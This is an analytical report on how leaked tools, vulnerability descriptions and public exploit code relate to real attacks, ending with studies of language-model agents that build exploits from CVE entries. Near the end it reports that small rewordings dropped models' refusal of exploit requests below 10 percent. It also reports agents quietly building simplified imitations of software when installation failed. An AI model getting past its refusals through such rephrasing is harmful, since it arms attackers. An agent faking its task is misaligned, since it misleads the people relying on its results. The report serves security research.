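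People may have studied the patch less than its importance deserved. When the tools came out on 14 April, security researchers ran them on test machines and warned that they worked. Fortune (2017) reported that those machines lacked the March update, which became clear only after Microsoft's announcement late that evening. If specialists had overlooked the patch, many attackers probably had too. A small attack could also have gone unnoticed, so the quiet month does not prove that nobody had an exploit.

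RiskSense had a working exploit to take apart and still took 25 days from the dump to publish its source code, which gives a rough idea of the effort involved. A team with only the patch would have had a harder job. Some group would probably have managed it eventually, but it would have had less reason than RiskSense to publish the result.

### Who had the tools before the leak

At least one other group was using some of the Equation Group's methods before anyone published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how the espionage group Buckeye, which Axios links to China, used a version of DoublePulsar as early as 31 March 2016, more than a year before the dump. Buckeye installed it with its own exploit tool, which relied on two zero-days. MS17-010 later fixed one of them, which EternalRomance also used. The other stayed unpatched until March 2019.

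Buckeye never used the leaked Fuzzbunch framework, and its version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one, so it had probably not obtained the Shadow Brokers' collection. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack. Lechtik and Grossman (2019) likewise concluded in *UPSynergy* that Buckeye seemed to have developed its exploit tool in-house. In 2021 Check Point reported evidence that other attackers might have had some of the Equation Group's tools more than two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

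An agency can therefore lose a tool by using it against someone able to record the attack. Secrecy would not have kept the tools from every skilled opponent. But Symantec reported only a handful of targets, in places such as Hong Kong, Belgium and Vietnam, whereas the public release led to tens of thousands of infections in a week. Spies have good reason to use such a tool sparingly, and publication gave it to people who had no reason to hold back.

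### The warning to Microsoft

Microsoft seems to have patched the flaw before the dump because the NSA told the company about it. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, which allowed the company to prepare the March update. According to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017), Microsoft told reporters on 14 April that nobody except journalists had contacted it about the released material. These statements can both be true if the NSA described the flaw without mentioning the stolen files, but the claim that it warned Microsoft rests on unnamed officials.

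If they were right, a private description gave Microsoft enough to fix the flaw a month before attackers received the tool. On the day of the dump, Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) announced that most of the exploits were already patched. According to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft patches most NSA Windows exploits*, Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind nine of the 12 Windows exploits, four of them with the March update, and the other three did not work on versions of Windows it still supported.

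By 12 May the patch had been available for 59 days, and WannaCry's exploit worked only on machines without it. Some owners had no patch to install, because Microsoft did not at first issue one for older systems such as Windows XP. Many others had not updated. Attackers kept looking for these machines after the outbreak. Rapid7 (2017) saw scanning of the file-sharing port increase from 12 May, and most of the scans were for this flaw.

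The NSA could have given owners much more time to patch. It had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and some of its officials had discussed telling Microsoft earlier. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, argued that disclosing every flaw the agency found would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Critics asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the exploits before Microsoft had a patch ready.

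Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the private warning had worked but that a senior official should have told the public how serious this particular patch was. More owners might then have installed it before April, but attackers, who did not yet have the tool, would also have learned which of Microsoft's patches to study.

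## Cases and statistics that separate description from code

Two years after WannaCry, Microsoft gave the kind of public warning McNerney had wanted. BlueKeep was a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service that let an attacker take over older machines without a password. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019 and, according to Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit*, stressed that a self-spreading program could use the flaw as WannaCry had used EternalBlue. This time attackers knew which patch to study, but the researchers who built exploits over the next few months mostly kept them private or published versions with the dangerous part removed. Most attackers would therefore have had to write their own exploit.

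Specialists expected someone to publish a full exploit quickly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *An Update on the Microsoft Windows RDP "Bluekeep" Vulnerability (CVE-2019-0708)* called a reliable exploit "non-trivial" to develop but doubted that defenders had more than a week. They had until 6 September, 115 days after the patch, when the developers of Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for security testers, released a BlueKeep module. According to Rapid7's *Initial exploit PR for BlueKeep* (2019), a contributor had sent in a proof of concept earlier that summer, and a group of experienced developers had been testing and extending it since.

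Even this module left its users a lot to do. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) explains that the module could check whether a machine was probably vulnerable. To exploit the machine, the user had to enter details of the target by hand, including how Windows arranged memory on that kind of machine, and a wrong entry crashed the target.

Attackers had done little with BlueKeep before the Metasploit module came out. Rapid7 had recorded a rise in hostile traffic when the flaw became public, but by September it had seen far fewer opportunistic attacks than it expected, even though just over a million vulnerable machines were still reachable from the internet. After the module's release, crashes of the remote desktop service rose from 10 to 100 a day, starting on 6 September, according to a Microsoft finding reported by Security Affairs. Decoy machines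 belonging to the researcher Kevin Beaumont began to crash on 23 October, and, according to SecurityWeek, he realised on 2 November that BlueKeep was the cause. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) described the attacks as an attempt at mass exploitation. Microsoft (2019) confirmed that the attackers, who were installing software to mine cryptocurrency, were using the Metasploit module.

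The first known mass attacks came 162 days after the patch but only 47 days after the code. Some of the September crashes probably came from testers trying out the module, and SecurityWeek noted that skilled groups could have used the flaw earlier unnoticed. The code was also much weaker than what the Shadow Brokers had released. Microsoft found people breaking into machines by hand with an unstable tool, and no worm like WannaCry followed.

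### Documents without the tools

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing internal documents from the CIA's hacking division under the name Vault 7. The first batch held 8,761 documents and files, including descriptions of tools and notes from tests. WikiLeaks said it would hold back the working cyberweapons until people had agreed on how to analyse and disarm them.

Cisco engineers read the documents and found signs of a flaw in the company's network switches. On 17 March Cisco announced that the flaw affected more than 300 models. It had no patch yet and told customers to turn off an old remote-login service. On 10 April, 34 days after the leak, a researcher named Artem Kondratenko published a working exploit for one of the models. The CIA's own exploit had not come out, but the leaked notes described how it behaved in tests, and Kondratenko worked out the rest on his own switch. Cisco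 did not release a patch until May, so holding back the code had delayed a public exploit, but not long enough for the company to fix the flaw first.

The documents also helped defenders. Symantec compared the dates in one tool's change log with malware it had been collecting for years, and they matched closely enough for it to connect the CIA's tools to attacks on at least 40 targets in 16 countries.

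WikiLeaks later published some of the source code. On 31 March it released Marble, which disguised text inside malware to make its origin harder to trace, and on 9 November it released Hive, a system for controlling machines the CIA had already broken into. Neither tool could break into a computer. In October 2022, almost five years after Hive's release, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 captured what it said was the first Hive-based malware it had seen in the wild. The attacker had used a flaw in unrelated equipment to get in. WannaCry came 28 days after EternalBlue was released. This is partly because criminals can easily write or buy software for controlling hijacked machines, while reliable exploits for widespread flaws are scarce.

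On 8 December 2020, the American security company FireEye announced that intruders had copied the tools its staff used to test clients' defences. FireEye did not release the tools to the public. It published more than 300 detection rules, which list patterns in a tool's files or traffic so that security software can recognise it, and a list of 16 known flaws that customers should patch first. It said that none of the tools contained a zero-day exploit.

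A detection rule describes what a tool looks like but gives the reader nothing to run. Among attackers, the thief who stole the tool gains the most from reading the rule, because it shows which patterns to change. FireEye said at the time that it had seen no one using its stolen tools, and no wave of infections followed like the one after the Shadow Brokers' dump.

This is only weak evidence that withholding the tools prevented attacks. The U.S. government later blamed the wider campaign that included the theft on Russian intelligence, which has its own tools and had little reason to give these to criminals. FireEye also said that many of the tools were already public in some form. Even if someone had published the rest, criminals would have gained much less from them than from a zero-day.

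### Exploits within days

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. An attacker could plant false addresses in DNS servers and send visitors to a fake site. The weakness was in the design of the system, so it affected many vendors' products. Those vendors released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky said only that the flaw was serious, asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and promised the details at a conference on 6 August.

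The patches revealed little because they made forged answers harder to pass off in general, without pointing to the particular trick Kaminsky had found. The details stayed secret for 13 days, until another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a guess close to the truth on 21 July. A security company that Kaminsky had briefed then posted the full explanation, apparently by mistake, and took it down too late. Two days later Metasploit had a working exploit. By the end of the month attackers had used the flaw on an AT&T server in Texas to redirect traffic from companies including the employer of HD Moore, who had helped write the exploit.

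The 13 days of secrecy still helped. The share of vulnerable servers among those tested on Kaminsky's website fell from 86 percent in the first days to 52 percent by 24 July. Without the secrecy, attackers would probably have had an exploit while most of these servers were still vulnerable.

Defenders had even less time with React2Shell, a flaw in the server-side part of React, a free software library behind a large share of modern websites. The flaw let anyone run code on an affected server by sending it one specially built request. React's developers published an advisory and a patch on 3 December 2025. Amazon reported that within hours, groups connected with the Chinese state were trying to exploit the flaw. Many of the first public exploits did not work, including some that language models had apparently written, but attackers tried them anyway. Amazon watched one attacker send and adjust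 116 requests over 52 minutes on 4 December. By the end of that day, a researcher had published a working exploit.

The patch, rather than the advisory, may have made this so quick, because React is open source and anyone could compare the old code with the new. In Kaminsky's case the patch hid the flaw, and people learned how the attack worked almost entirely from the written explanation. His case is therefore stronger evidence that a written description can be enough to build an attack.

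### Leaks that mixed code with prose

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal data, including source code, exploits, invoices and email.

Criminals used the exploits first. One was a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player, which most browsers then ran. By 7 July, the makers of several exploit kits had added it to their products, which criminals buy or rent to try a set of exploits on everyone who visits a web page. Adobe released its patch on 8 July, so ordinary criminals briefly had a government-grade exploit that no one could patch against.

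The spyware itself took longer to turn up. A group that the Finnish security company F-Secure calls Callisto used it in early 2016. F-Secure concluded that the group had installed it from ready-made files in the leak and had not touched the source code. Reuse of the source code was rarer, but in 2020, five years after the leak, the security company Kaspersky found an espionage program whose makers had adapted Hacking Team's code. The program hid in the software a computer runs before it starts its operating system.

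Hacking Team's leaked emails mostly helped journalists, human rights groups and security researchers. Journalists and human rights groups used them to identify the company's customers, including Sudan and Ethiopia, and in 2016 the Italian government withdrew the company's general export licence. In one exchange, a Russian exploit seller offered Hacking Team an exploit for Silverlight, a Microsoft browser add-on. Kaspersky's analysts learned of the offer from press reports, found an older proof of concept by the same man and wrote a detection rule based on his programming habits. In late 2015 the rule caught a new zero-day exploit, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2016. Kaspersky knew whom to look for because of the emails, but it also needed a sample of his code to find the exploit.

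In August 2021, an angry partner of Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, published the gang's training manuals. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone who objected began releasing tens of thousands of its internal messages, followed by the source code of its ransomware.

Within weeks, a group called NB65 was using a modified version of the code to attack Russian organisations, and in early 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit offered its partners a version based on Conti's. The messages gave analysts an unusually full picture of the gang's salaries, departments and hiring. Bostrom would call this kind of material a template hazard, though no one has shown that another gang reorganised itself on Conti's model. The messages also showed that Conti was developing attacks on the firmware of Intel chips, which warned defenders but could also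 have given other gangs the idea.

Conti's manuals are hard to classify as description or code because they were written instructions, in Russian, that included commands a reader could copy and run. Analysts at Cisco who translated them thought the instructions were detailed enough for even amateurs to carry out an attack. Readers still needed the programs that the manuals referred to and a way into a victim's network.

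How many people learned from the written accounts is unknown. Analysts can match reused code in malware to the original, but someone who reads a manual and writes new software leaves nothing to match. This problem affects most of the evidence on the question, because studies of reuse will tend to find that attackers rely on existing code even if they also learn a great deal from accounts.

### Published code and recorded attacks

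Studies that cover thousands of flaws provide a better sample than a handful of famous cases. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) asked how often attackers use the flaws that researchers publish. They started from 49,599 flaws in the U.S. government's national database. Of these and a few others, 8,122 had a proof of concept in Exploit-DB, a public collection. Another list covered 114 flaws from more than 90 black-market exploit kits. They then checked which flaws appeared among the 1,277 that Symantec's products had detected in real malware and network attacks.

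Symantec had seen attacks on 76 percent of the flaws in exploit kits, 4 percent of those that had a public proof of concept but were not in a kit, and 2 percent of those with neither. A proof of concept thus went with twice the rate of observed attacks, but the rate was still low. Only 393 of the 1,277 attacked flaws had an entry in Exploit-DB, so attackers had presumably written their own exploits for the other 884 or obtained them privately.

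The gap between 4 and 76 percent fits the idea that a packaged tool leaves an attacker far less to do than a proof of concept does, but it exaggerates the effect of packaging. Criminals buy kits to attack people, so a flaw that a kit targets is already close to being exploited. Kit makers also choose flaws they expect to be able to exploit against many victims.

That choice illustrates the main difficulty with all such statistics. A flaw worth exploiting attracts both code and attacks, so the two can go together even if neither causes the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 flaws are in popular software and 900 are in obscure software. Attackers exploit 40 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second, whether or not anyone publishes code. Researchers also prefer popular software, and they publish exploits for 80 of the first group and 100 of the second. Attackers then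 exploit 33 of the 180 flaws that have public code (18 percent) and 16 of the 820 that have none (2 percent). Public code appears to make an attack nine times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

Allodi and Massacci dealt with part of the problem by borrowing a method from medicine, where researchers linked smoking to lung cancer by comparing patients who had the disease with similar patients who did not. They drew random samples of flaws whose potential damage matched that of the attacked flaws, and repeated the sampling 400 times. Among flaws with medium or high CVSS severity scores, attackers had used 5 percent of those sampled from the national database, 12 percent of those with a public proof of concept and 82 percent of those in kits. Differences in potential damage therefore don't explain the gap. Matching on damage does not remove the effect of popularity, though,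 and their appendix covers controls for the software and the year separately.

In 2013, Allodi and Massacci thought that using proofs of concept to decide what to patch might bring "some additional but not large risk reduction". But in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), they rated proofs of concept a significantly better guide than the severity score, and black-market exploits better still. Both studies are limited by Symantec's data, which come from antivirus and network products that are good at catching widespread attacks but likely to miss a spy who uses a flaw on one target.

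The studies also show that researchers and attackers prefer different flaws. In Exploit-DB, 71 percent of flaws fell in the easiest of three grades for the conditions an attack requires, compared with 57 percent of attacked flaws and 32 percent of those in exploit kits. Over half the flaws in kits combined medium difficulty with high impact, compared with 9 percent of those in Exploit-DB. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers accept extra effort when the reward is high. Researchers may publish an exploit to earn a bounty or show off their skills, and an easy flaw is enough for either. Many public proofs of concept may therefore be harmless because no one wants to attack the flaws they exploit.

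How a flaw is disclosed also affects attacks. In full disclosure, a researcher publishes the details to everyone at once. In limited disclosure, the vendor or a coordinating body hears first and has time to prepare a patch. Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws disclosed each way and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. The journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), found that full disclosure made attacks come earlier but didn't change their total volume.

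If that is right, limited disclosure gives defenders time, as Kaminsky's 13 days did. But this comparison doesn't separate code from prose, since a full disclosure can consist of a few paragraphs, and a limited one can end with a public exploit once the patch is out. The confounding problem applies here too, since a researcher may go public because a flaw is serious and the vendor has ignored it.

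Companies with thousands of flaws to patch care less about causes than about which flaws attackers will use next. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that each flaw will be attacked. The first version, described by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), predicted exploitation within a year of disclosure. The third, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), predicts exploitation within the next 30 days and was trained on 6.4 million observed attempts. It predicted exploitation better than severity scores, the U.S. government's list of exploited flaws, and a rule of patching whatever had a Metasploit module, so a finished public exploit is a useful warning but a poor basis for deciding what to patch if used alone.

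EPSS uses public exploit code as one of its inputs. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the others, including the vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in its description and how often people mention it online. Several of these help predict attacks because they indicate how attractive a flaw is. Exploit code may get a large weight for the same reason, so researchers can't use the weight to work out how many attacks would disappear if no one had published the code. Outsiders also can't recalculate the weight, because the organisation behind EPSS doesn't share its data or the model.

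BlueKeep is a better test of cause and effect because we can compare the same flaw before and after the code came out. The flaw was just as attractive to attackers on 5 September as on 6 September, yet crashes rose tenfold. WannaCry's two versions allow a similar comparison for EternalBlue. Such cases are rare, however, and no one knows how typical they are.

### Public tools in real malware

The flaw databases leave out tools for other parts of an attack, such as hiding a program in memory or controlling a machine remotely. Security researchers publish many of these tools for testers and students. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Paul Litvak (2020) of the Israeli security company Intezer mapped which of them real attackers used. He noted that people had argued for years about publishing such tools with very little evidence on either side.

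In *The OST map*, Litvak explains that he compiled each tool in many configurations, extracted the resulting patterns of machine code, and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a larger total of 129.

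He found that attackers at every level, from petty criminals to state groups, used public tools. The most popular were libraries for running a program inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Weaker groups copied code without understanding it, often leaving in text that gave them away, while more capable groups adapted it to their own software. Turla, a sophisticated espionage group, used Metasploit for anonymity, because if an attack failed, defenders would find only a tool anyone could have downloaded.

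Such tools are also common in other counts. Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers controlling malware in 2020. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that Metasploit and the commercial testing program Cobalt Strike were the most common, together accounting for about a quarter of the servers. Legitimate testers run the same programs, so some of those servers may have been theirs.

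Neither count measures what attackers would have done without the public tools. One of Litvak's findings suggests that some would have found substitutes. Attackers rarely used public tools for stealing passwords, because underground forums offered better ones. Where criminals have better alternatives, keeping researchers' code private would hardly hinder them but would deprive testers of it. Litvak doubted the benefits of tools that package everything an intruder needs, but said he lacked hard data on how much publication helps defenders.

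He also found that attackers seldom used tools that required deeper understanding, even powerful ones. He therefore proposed that researchers make the tools they publish harder to use. He also suggested putting unusual values in the code so that defenders can recognise it. The developer of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows logins, had done this by giving its forged passes a default lifetime of ten years. Similarly, Intezer searched for code from one popular public library and found almost undetected malware from Lazarus, the group Symantec blamed for WannaCry.

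Litvak's map can record copied code but not what attackers learned by reading. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* lists blogs and hacking forums alongside leaked source code and proofs of concept as sources of material for malware developers. How much each source contributes is still unknown.

### Flaws that are easy to rebuild from words

In the cases above, a public exploit appeared between about a day and almost four months after the description, and the type of flaw explains part of the difference.

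| Flaw | Description public | Working exploit public | Days between | What the exploit had to get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueKeep | 14 May 2019, with a patch | 6 September 2019 | 115 | The memory layout of each type of target |
| Cisco switches | 7 March 2017, in CIA documents | 10 April 2017 | 34 | The memory layout of one version of the software |
| Kaminsky's DNS flaw | 21 July 2008 | 23 July 2008 | 2 | Forged messages in a public format |
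| React2Shell | 3 December 2025, with a patch | 4 December 2025 | 1 | One web request in the right form |

BlueKeep and the Cisco flaw involved memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites part of a program's memory. Causing a crash this way is often fairly easy, but to take control, the attacker has to know what is stored where, which varies with the software version and sometimes with the machine. A reader can learn from a written description which part of the program is faulty, but must still work out the memory layout by experiment for each kind of target.

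A logic flaw is a mistake in what a program allows. The program may skip a password check, accept a message without verifying it, or treat a visitor's text as a command. An attacker doesn't have to manipulate memory to exploit the flaw, and the same input usually works on every copy of the program. An accurate sentence about what the program fails to check can therefore give an attacker most of the exploit. The factory passwords Mirai used were an extreme case.

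An attack is also easier to rebuild from a description when the target software is free to download, as React is, because the reader can test each attempt in private. Someone studying an expensive piece of network equipment has to buy one first. An attack that needs only one flaw is easier to rebuild than one that chains several together, because a description of the chain has to be complete for every flaw. It also helps if a failed attempt does no visible damage. Each wrong guess with BlueKeep could crash the target and alert its owner, while the attacker Amazon watched could keep adjusting requests for nearly an hour.

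The table gives publication dates, and a working exploit can exist long before it is published. Several researchers had working BlueKeep exploits well before September but kept them private. The 115 days therefore reflect their restraint as well as the difficulty of exploiting the flaw, and an attacker with the same skills could have had a working exploit much sooner.

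## Language models that turn descriptions into exploits

In most of the cases above, a skilled person turned the written description into an exploit. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether a language model can do the same. They give the model tools for reading files and running commands, and it tries something, reads the result and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time or money. A model used this way is called an agent.

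The description usually comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws, each with its own number. A typical entry describes the flaw in a sentence or two, lists the affected versions and the type of weakness, and links to the patch and to advisories, in which vendors or researchers explain the flaw.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87 percent) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one without the descriptions. The agent could exploit flaws that someone had described but could rarely find them itself. Fifteen flaws are too few to establish a general success rate, and the first tests on larger sets found lower rates.

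### How researchers test an agent

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) ran one of these larger tests in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system, CVE-GENIE, divides the work among several agents. It first follows the links in a CVE entry to the program's source code and downloads the latest version that still has the flaw. It also collects the description, the patch and any advisories, and one agent condenses this material into notes for the others.

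Other agents then install the program. This is the slowest part, because CVE entries don't explain how to set up the software. One agent reads the code and works out what a finished installation should look like, and another installs the program.

Next, an agent tries to exploit the flaw. If the advisory includes a proof of concept, the agent adapts it. Otherwise it studies the code, tries an input, looks at what happened and adjusts.

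Finally, CVE-GENIE has to confirm that the attack worked. An agent writes a script that runs the exploit and prints a secret phrase only if the exploit triggers the flaw. If the flaw causes a crash, the script checks for the right error in the right part of the program. If the program fails to check permissions, the script can create a record and then check whether an outsider deleted it.

Other agents review the work because the models often took shortcuts. For example, when an installation failed, an agent might build a simplified imitation of the program instead. Of 15 entries that the full system had reproduced reliably, the system without reviewers reproduced 8, and a single agent that had to do everything reproduced none.

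CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per entry. If that average includes the failures, the whole experiment cost about $2,300, or $5.40 for each working exploit. All 841 entries were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In an earlier project that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours for each flaw. In a smaller trial, CVE-GENIE took an average of 18 minutes for each flaw it reproduced, though many of those flaws were easier.

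*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) lists the main reasons for the 413 failures. The agents could not set up the software in 110 cases, and another 52 runs failed because of errors in the virtual machines or the language models. In 198 more, the agents reached their limit of $5 or 45 minutes. About four-fifths of those 198 runs had run out of money, and roughly 41 percent of that group were stuck on installation. Together with the 110 setup failures, this means installation problems account for about 175 of the failures. For instance, the agents could not build any version of the forum software Discourse because its instructions were on a website they could not open.

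CVE-GENIE's success rate also varied by type of software. It reproduced 73 percent of the flaws in libraries (packages of code that other programs use), 45 percent of those in web applications and 18 percent of those in desktop programs.

Ullah and colleagues publicly released CVE-GENIE and the exploits it had produced so that other researchers could use them to test security tools. The release included exploits built from hundreds of public vulnerability descriptions, and anyone can use the system to try to produce more from newer entries.

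### What happens when information is missing

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 existing agents on three flaws, then ran the best three on 80 flaws in web software, pairing each agent with three language models. Given the source code and the CVE description, the best combination reproduced 22.5 percent of the flaws in three tries.

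The agents often wrote code that ran but did nothing harmful. When Liu and colleagues told them exactly where the flaw was, the best combination produced exploits that ran without errors in 70 percent of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21 percent. Many exploits failed because the program was not in the right state or because the agent had not logged in.

A separate experiment measured how much the login mattered, using 12 SQL injection flaws, which let a visitor's text run as a command to the website's database. The best agent triggered 67 percent of the flaws when the researchers supplied a login token, which proves to the website that a user has signed in. It triggered 50 percent when it had to log in by itself and 8 percent when it had no information about logging in. The same agent had reproduced no SQL injection flaws when it also had to set up the software.

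These agents did worse than CVE-GENIE, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the tests differed. Liu and colleagues barred their agents from using a web browser and chose mostly complete web applications, which often need a database and other services, while CVE-GENIE's set included many libraries. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that test methods often differ too much to compare results. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable.

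| Study | With less information | With more information |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No description: 7 percent of 15 flaws | CVE description: 87 percent |
| Ullah and colleagues | Source code and description: 60 percent of 15 flaws | Also the patch and advisory: 100 percent |
| Liu and colleagues | No login information: 8 percent of 12 flaws | A login token: 67 percent |
| Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AXE* | Access to the running program: 10 percent of 40 flaws | Also the source code, type of weakness and location: 30 percent |

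### Which details help most

Ullah and colleagues' figure is 100 percent because they chose 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE could already reproduce consistently. They then removed parts of each entry. Without the patch, CVE-GENIE reproduced only 10 of the 15, because the agents wasted time searching irrelevant parts of the code. Without the advisory, it reproduced 11. The advisories often specified software versions and ways to check the result, so most of these failures came from installation and checking rather than from the exploit itself. With only the description and the source code, it still reproduced 9. These differences are too small to show whether a patch or an advisory helps more.

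One of the flaws shows how the agents compensated for missing information. Its one-sentence description named the faulty function, the kind of input that caused the crash and the resulting error. With only that sentence and the source code, CVE-GENIE needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50 to produce an exploit. With the patch as well, it needed 9 minutes and $0.67. The patch included a test to confirm that the fix worked, and the agent based its exploit on that test. A vendor can therefore unintentionally publish something close to a proof of concept. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, often holds back such tests until most users have updated.

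When the researchers removed the patch but left the advisory, the agent did as well on this flaw as it had with all the material. The advisory contained a working example, the faulty code and a record of the error. No one has tested how much an error record helps by itself.

A published proof of concept seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. For the 25 most common types of weakness, CVE-GENIE reproduced 56 percent of the flaws that had a proof of concept and 43 percent of those that did not. But Ullah and colleagues state that 231 of their 428 successes had no proof of concept, although only about half of all the entries lacked one. That would mean CVE-GENIE succeeded slightly more often overall on entries without one, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the common types.

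Sajadi and colleagues tested whether agents can exploit a flaw without a written explanation of it. Their system, AXE, received the source code, a running copy of the program, the general type of weakness and the lines of code that contained it, but no description or patch. It exploited 12 of 40 critical flaws in web applications within five attempts. Other agents that could only probe the running program exploited 4. A single agent with the same information as AXE exploited 7, so more than half of AXE's lead over the probing agents may have come from the way it divides the work.

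According to Shaikh, agents that had the description scored at most 13 percent on the same 40 flaws. The agents were different, so this doesn't prove that a location helps more than a paragraph of explanation. But removing the technical explanation from a report while leaving in a file name and line number may not take out much that an agent needs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, varied the information more gradually. They asked 17 language models to write exploits for 68 flaws, giving them six levels of detail about each flaw, starting with the description alone. Adding the CVE number helped little. Most models then improved a great deal when they received data from the U.S. government's National Vulnerability Database, which usually lists the affected products and versions. Adding advisories and related material from GitHub, a site where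 developers share code, made much less difference.

No one ran the exploits, so the study measured only how good they looked. A language model compared each one with a published exploit and scored it out of 26, with some points for safety and documentation. On the harder group of flaws, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 17 points, and the company's newer GPT-5.2 came second with 16.

In early tests with simple prompts, GPT-5 refused more than 82 percent of requests for exploits and o3 refused about 40 percent. After the researchers made small changes to the wording, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10 percent, so these refusals did little to stop someone willing to rephrase a request.

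### Newer models

CVE-GENIE's models, o3 and o4-mini, came out in spring 2025, and newer models do much better on similar tasks. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in open-source programs, gives an agent a description of the flaw and the unpatched source code. Chen and colleagues explain that an exploit counts only if it crashes the unpatched version of the program and not the patched one. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best agent succeeded on 11.9 percent of the flaws. Anthropic reported 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 83.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The rate rose sevenfold in ten months, though part of the increase may be because Anthropic tested its own models with its own tools.

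Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, as BlueKeep showed. Anthropic tested the harder task on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. According to Chen and colleagues, hundreds of runs cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, which Anthropic said succeeded only in a test setup without some of the browser's defences. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

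Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory-corruption flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 as exploitable and, for more than half of those, wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In the 2017 and 2019 cases, exploits for memory-corruption flaws took the longest to rebuild from a description. If these results hold up outside the company, such flaws may no longer give defenders months of extra time.

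### From the laboratory to a live target

A high success rate in a laboratory can also reflect an easy target. Shaikh's system, FORGE, triggered 67.8 percent of 603 flaws from CVE-GENIE's set at an average cost of $1.50. But it attacked small applications that it wrote around each vulnerable package, rather than installing the original programs. These applications had few obstacles and displayed error messages. FORGE also left out memory-corruption flaws in C and C++ programs. Its result is therefore not comparable with CVE-GENIE's 51 percent.

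FORGE could not build a working application for 179 of the 603 flaws. When it could, the attack almost always worked, triggering the flaw in 409 of 424 cases. Triggering the flaw is the lowest of FORGE's three levels of success, and the highest requires full control of the application.

A real attacker could skip the installation, because the target is already running. But the attacker would first have to find a vulnerable target, and might then need a login or a way past a firewall. Someone might also notice the failed attempts. In the experiments, the researchers chose software known to be vulnerable, and the agents could fail repeatedly without anyone responding. AXE, for example, worked entirely in isolated containers.

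Many of the exploits are also only proofs of concept. CVE-GENIE counts a crash as a success, even though much work remains, such as making the exploit reliable and adding a payload. Its 18 minutes are therefore not comparable with the 22 days that Ablon and Bogart's professionals needed for a fully working exploit. The experiments also mostly used open-source software. An agent would have more trouble with a commercial program whose source code is secret, because it would have to work from the machine code.

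None of these studies gave an agent an account of an attack. A CVE entry names the product and the affected versions so that owners know what to update. Incident reports, such as those on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, mostly explain what the attackers did and how the organisation responded. Some of the weaknesses they mention may exist only in the organisation's own systems, which outsiders can't download and practise on.

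If an incident report includes a CVE number, readers can look up the entry, so the report mainly adds that the attack worked on a real target. A report that names no component or version probably helps an agent less than even a short CVE description would. But a report that identifies an unpatched flaw in widely used software helps an agent as much as a CVE entry would, even if the rest of the report is about one company.

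### Evidence from real attacks

An exploit seldom shows who or what wrote it, so we can't easily tell whether attackers use language models this way. Attackers did try the faulty React2Shell exploits that language models had apparently written, which is one hint that they might. In September 2025 Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI, a program that lets language models operate security tools, against flaws that the software company Citrix had disclosed a few days earlier. Some claimed to have succeeded, but forum posts are weak evidence.

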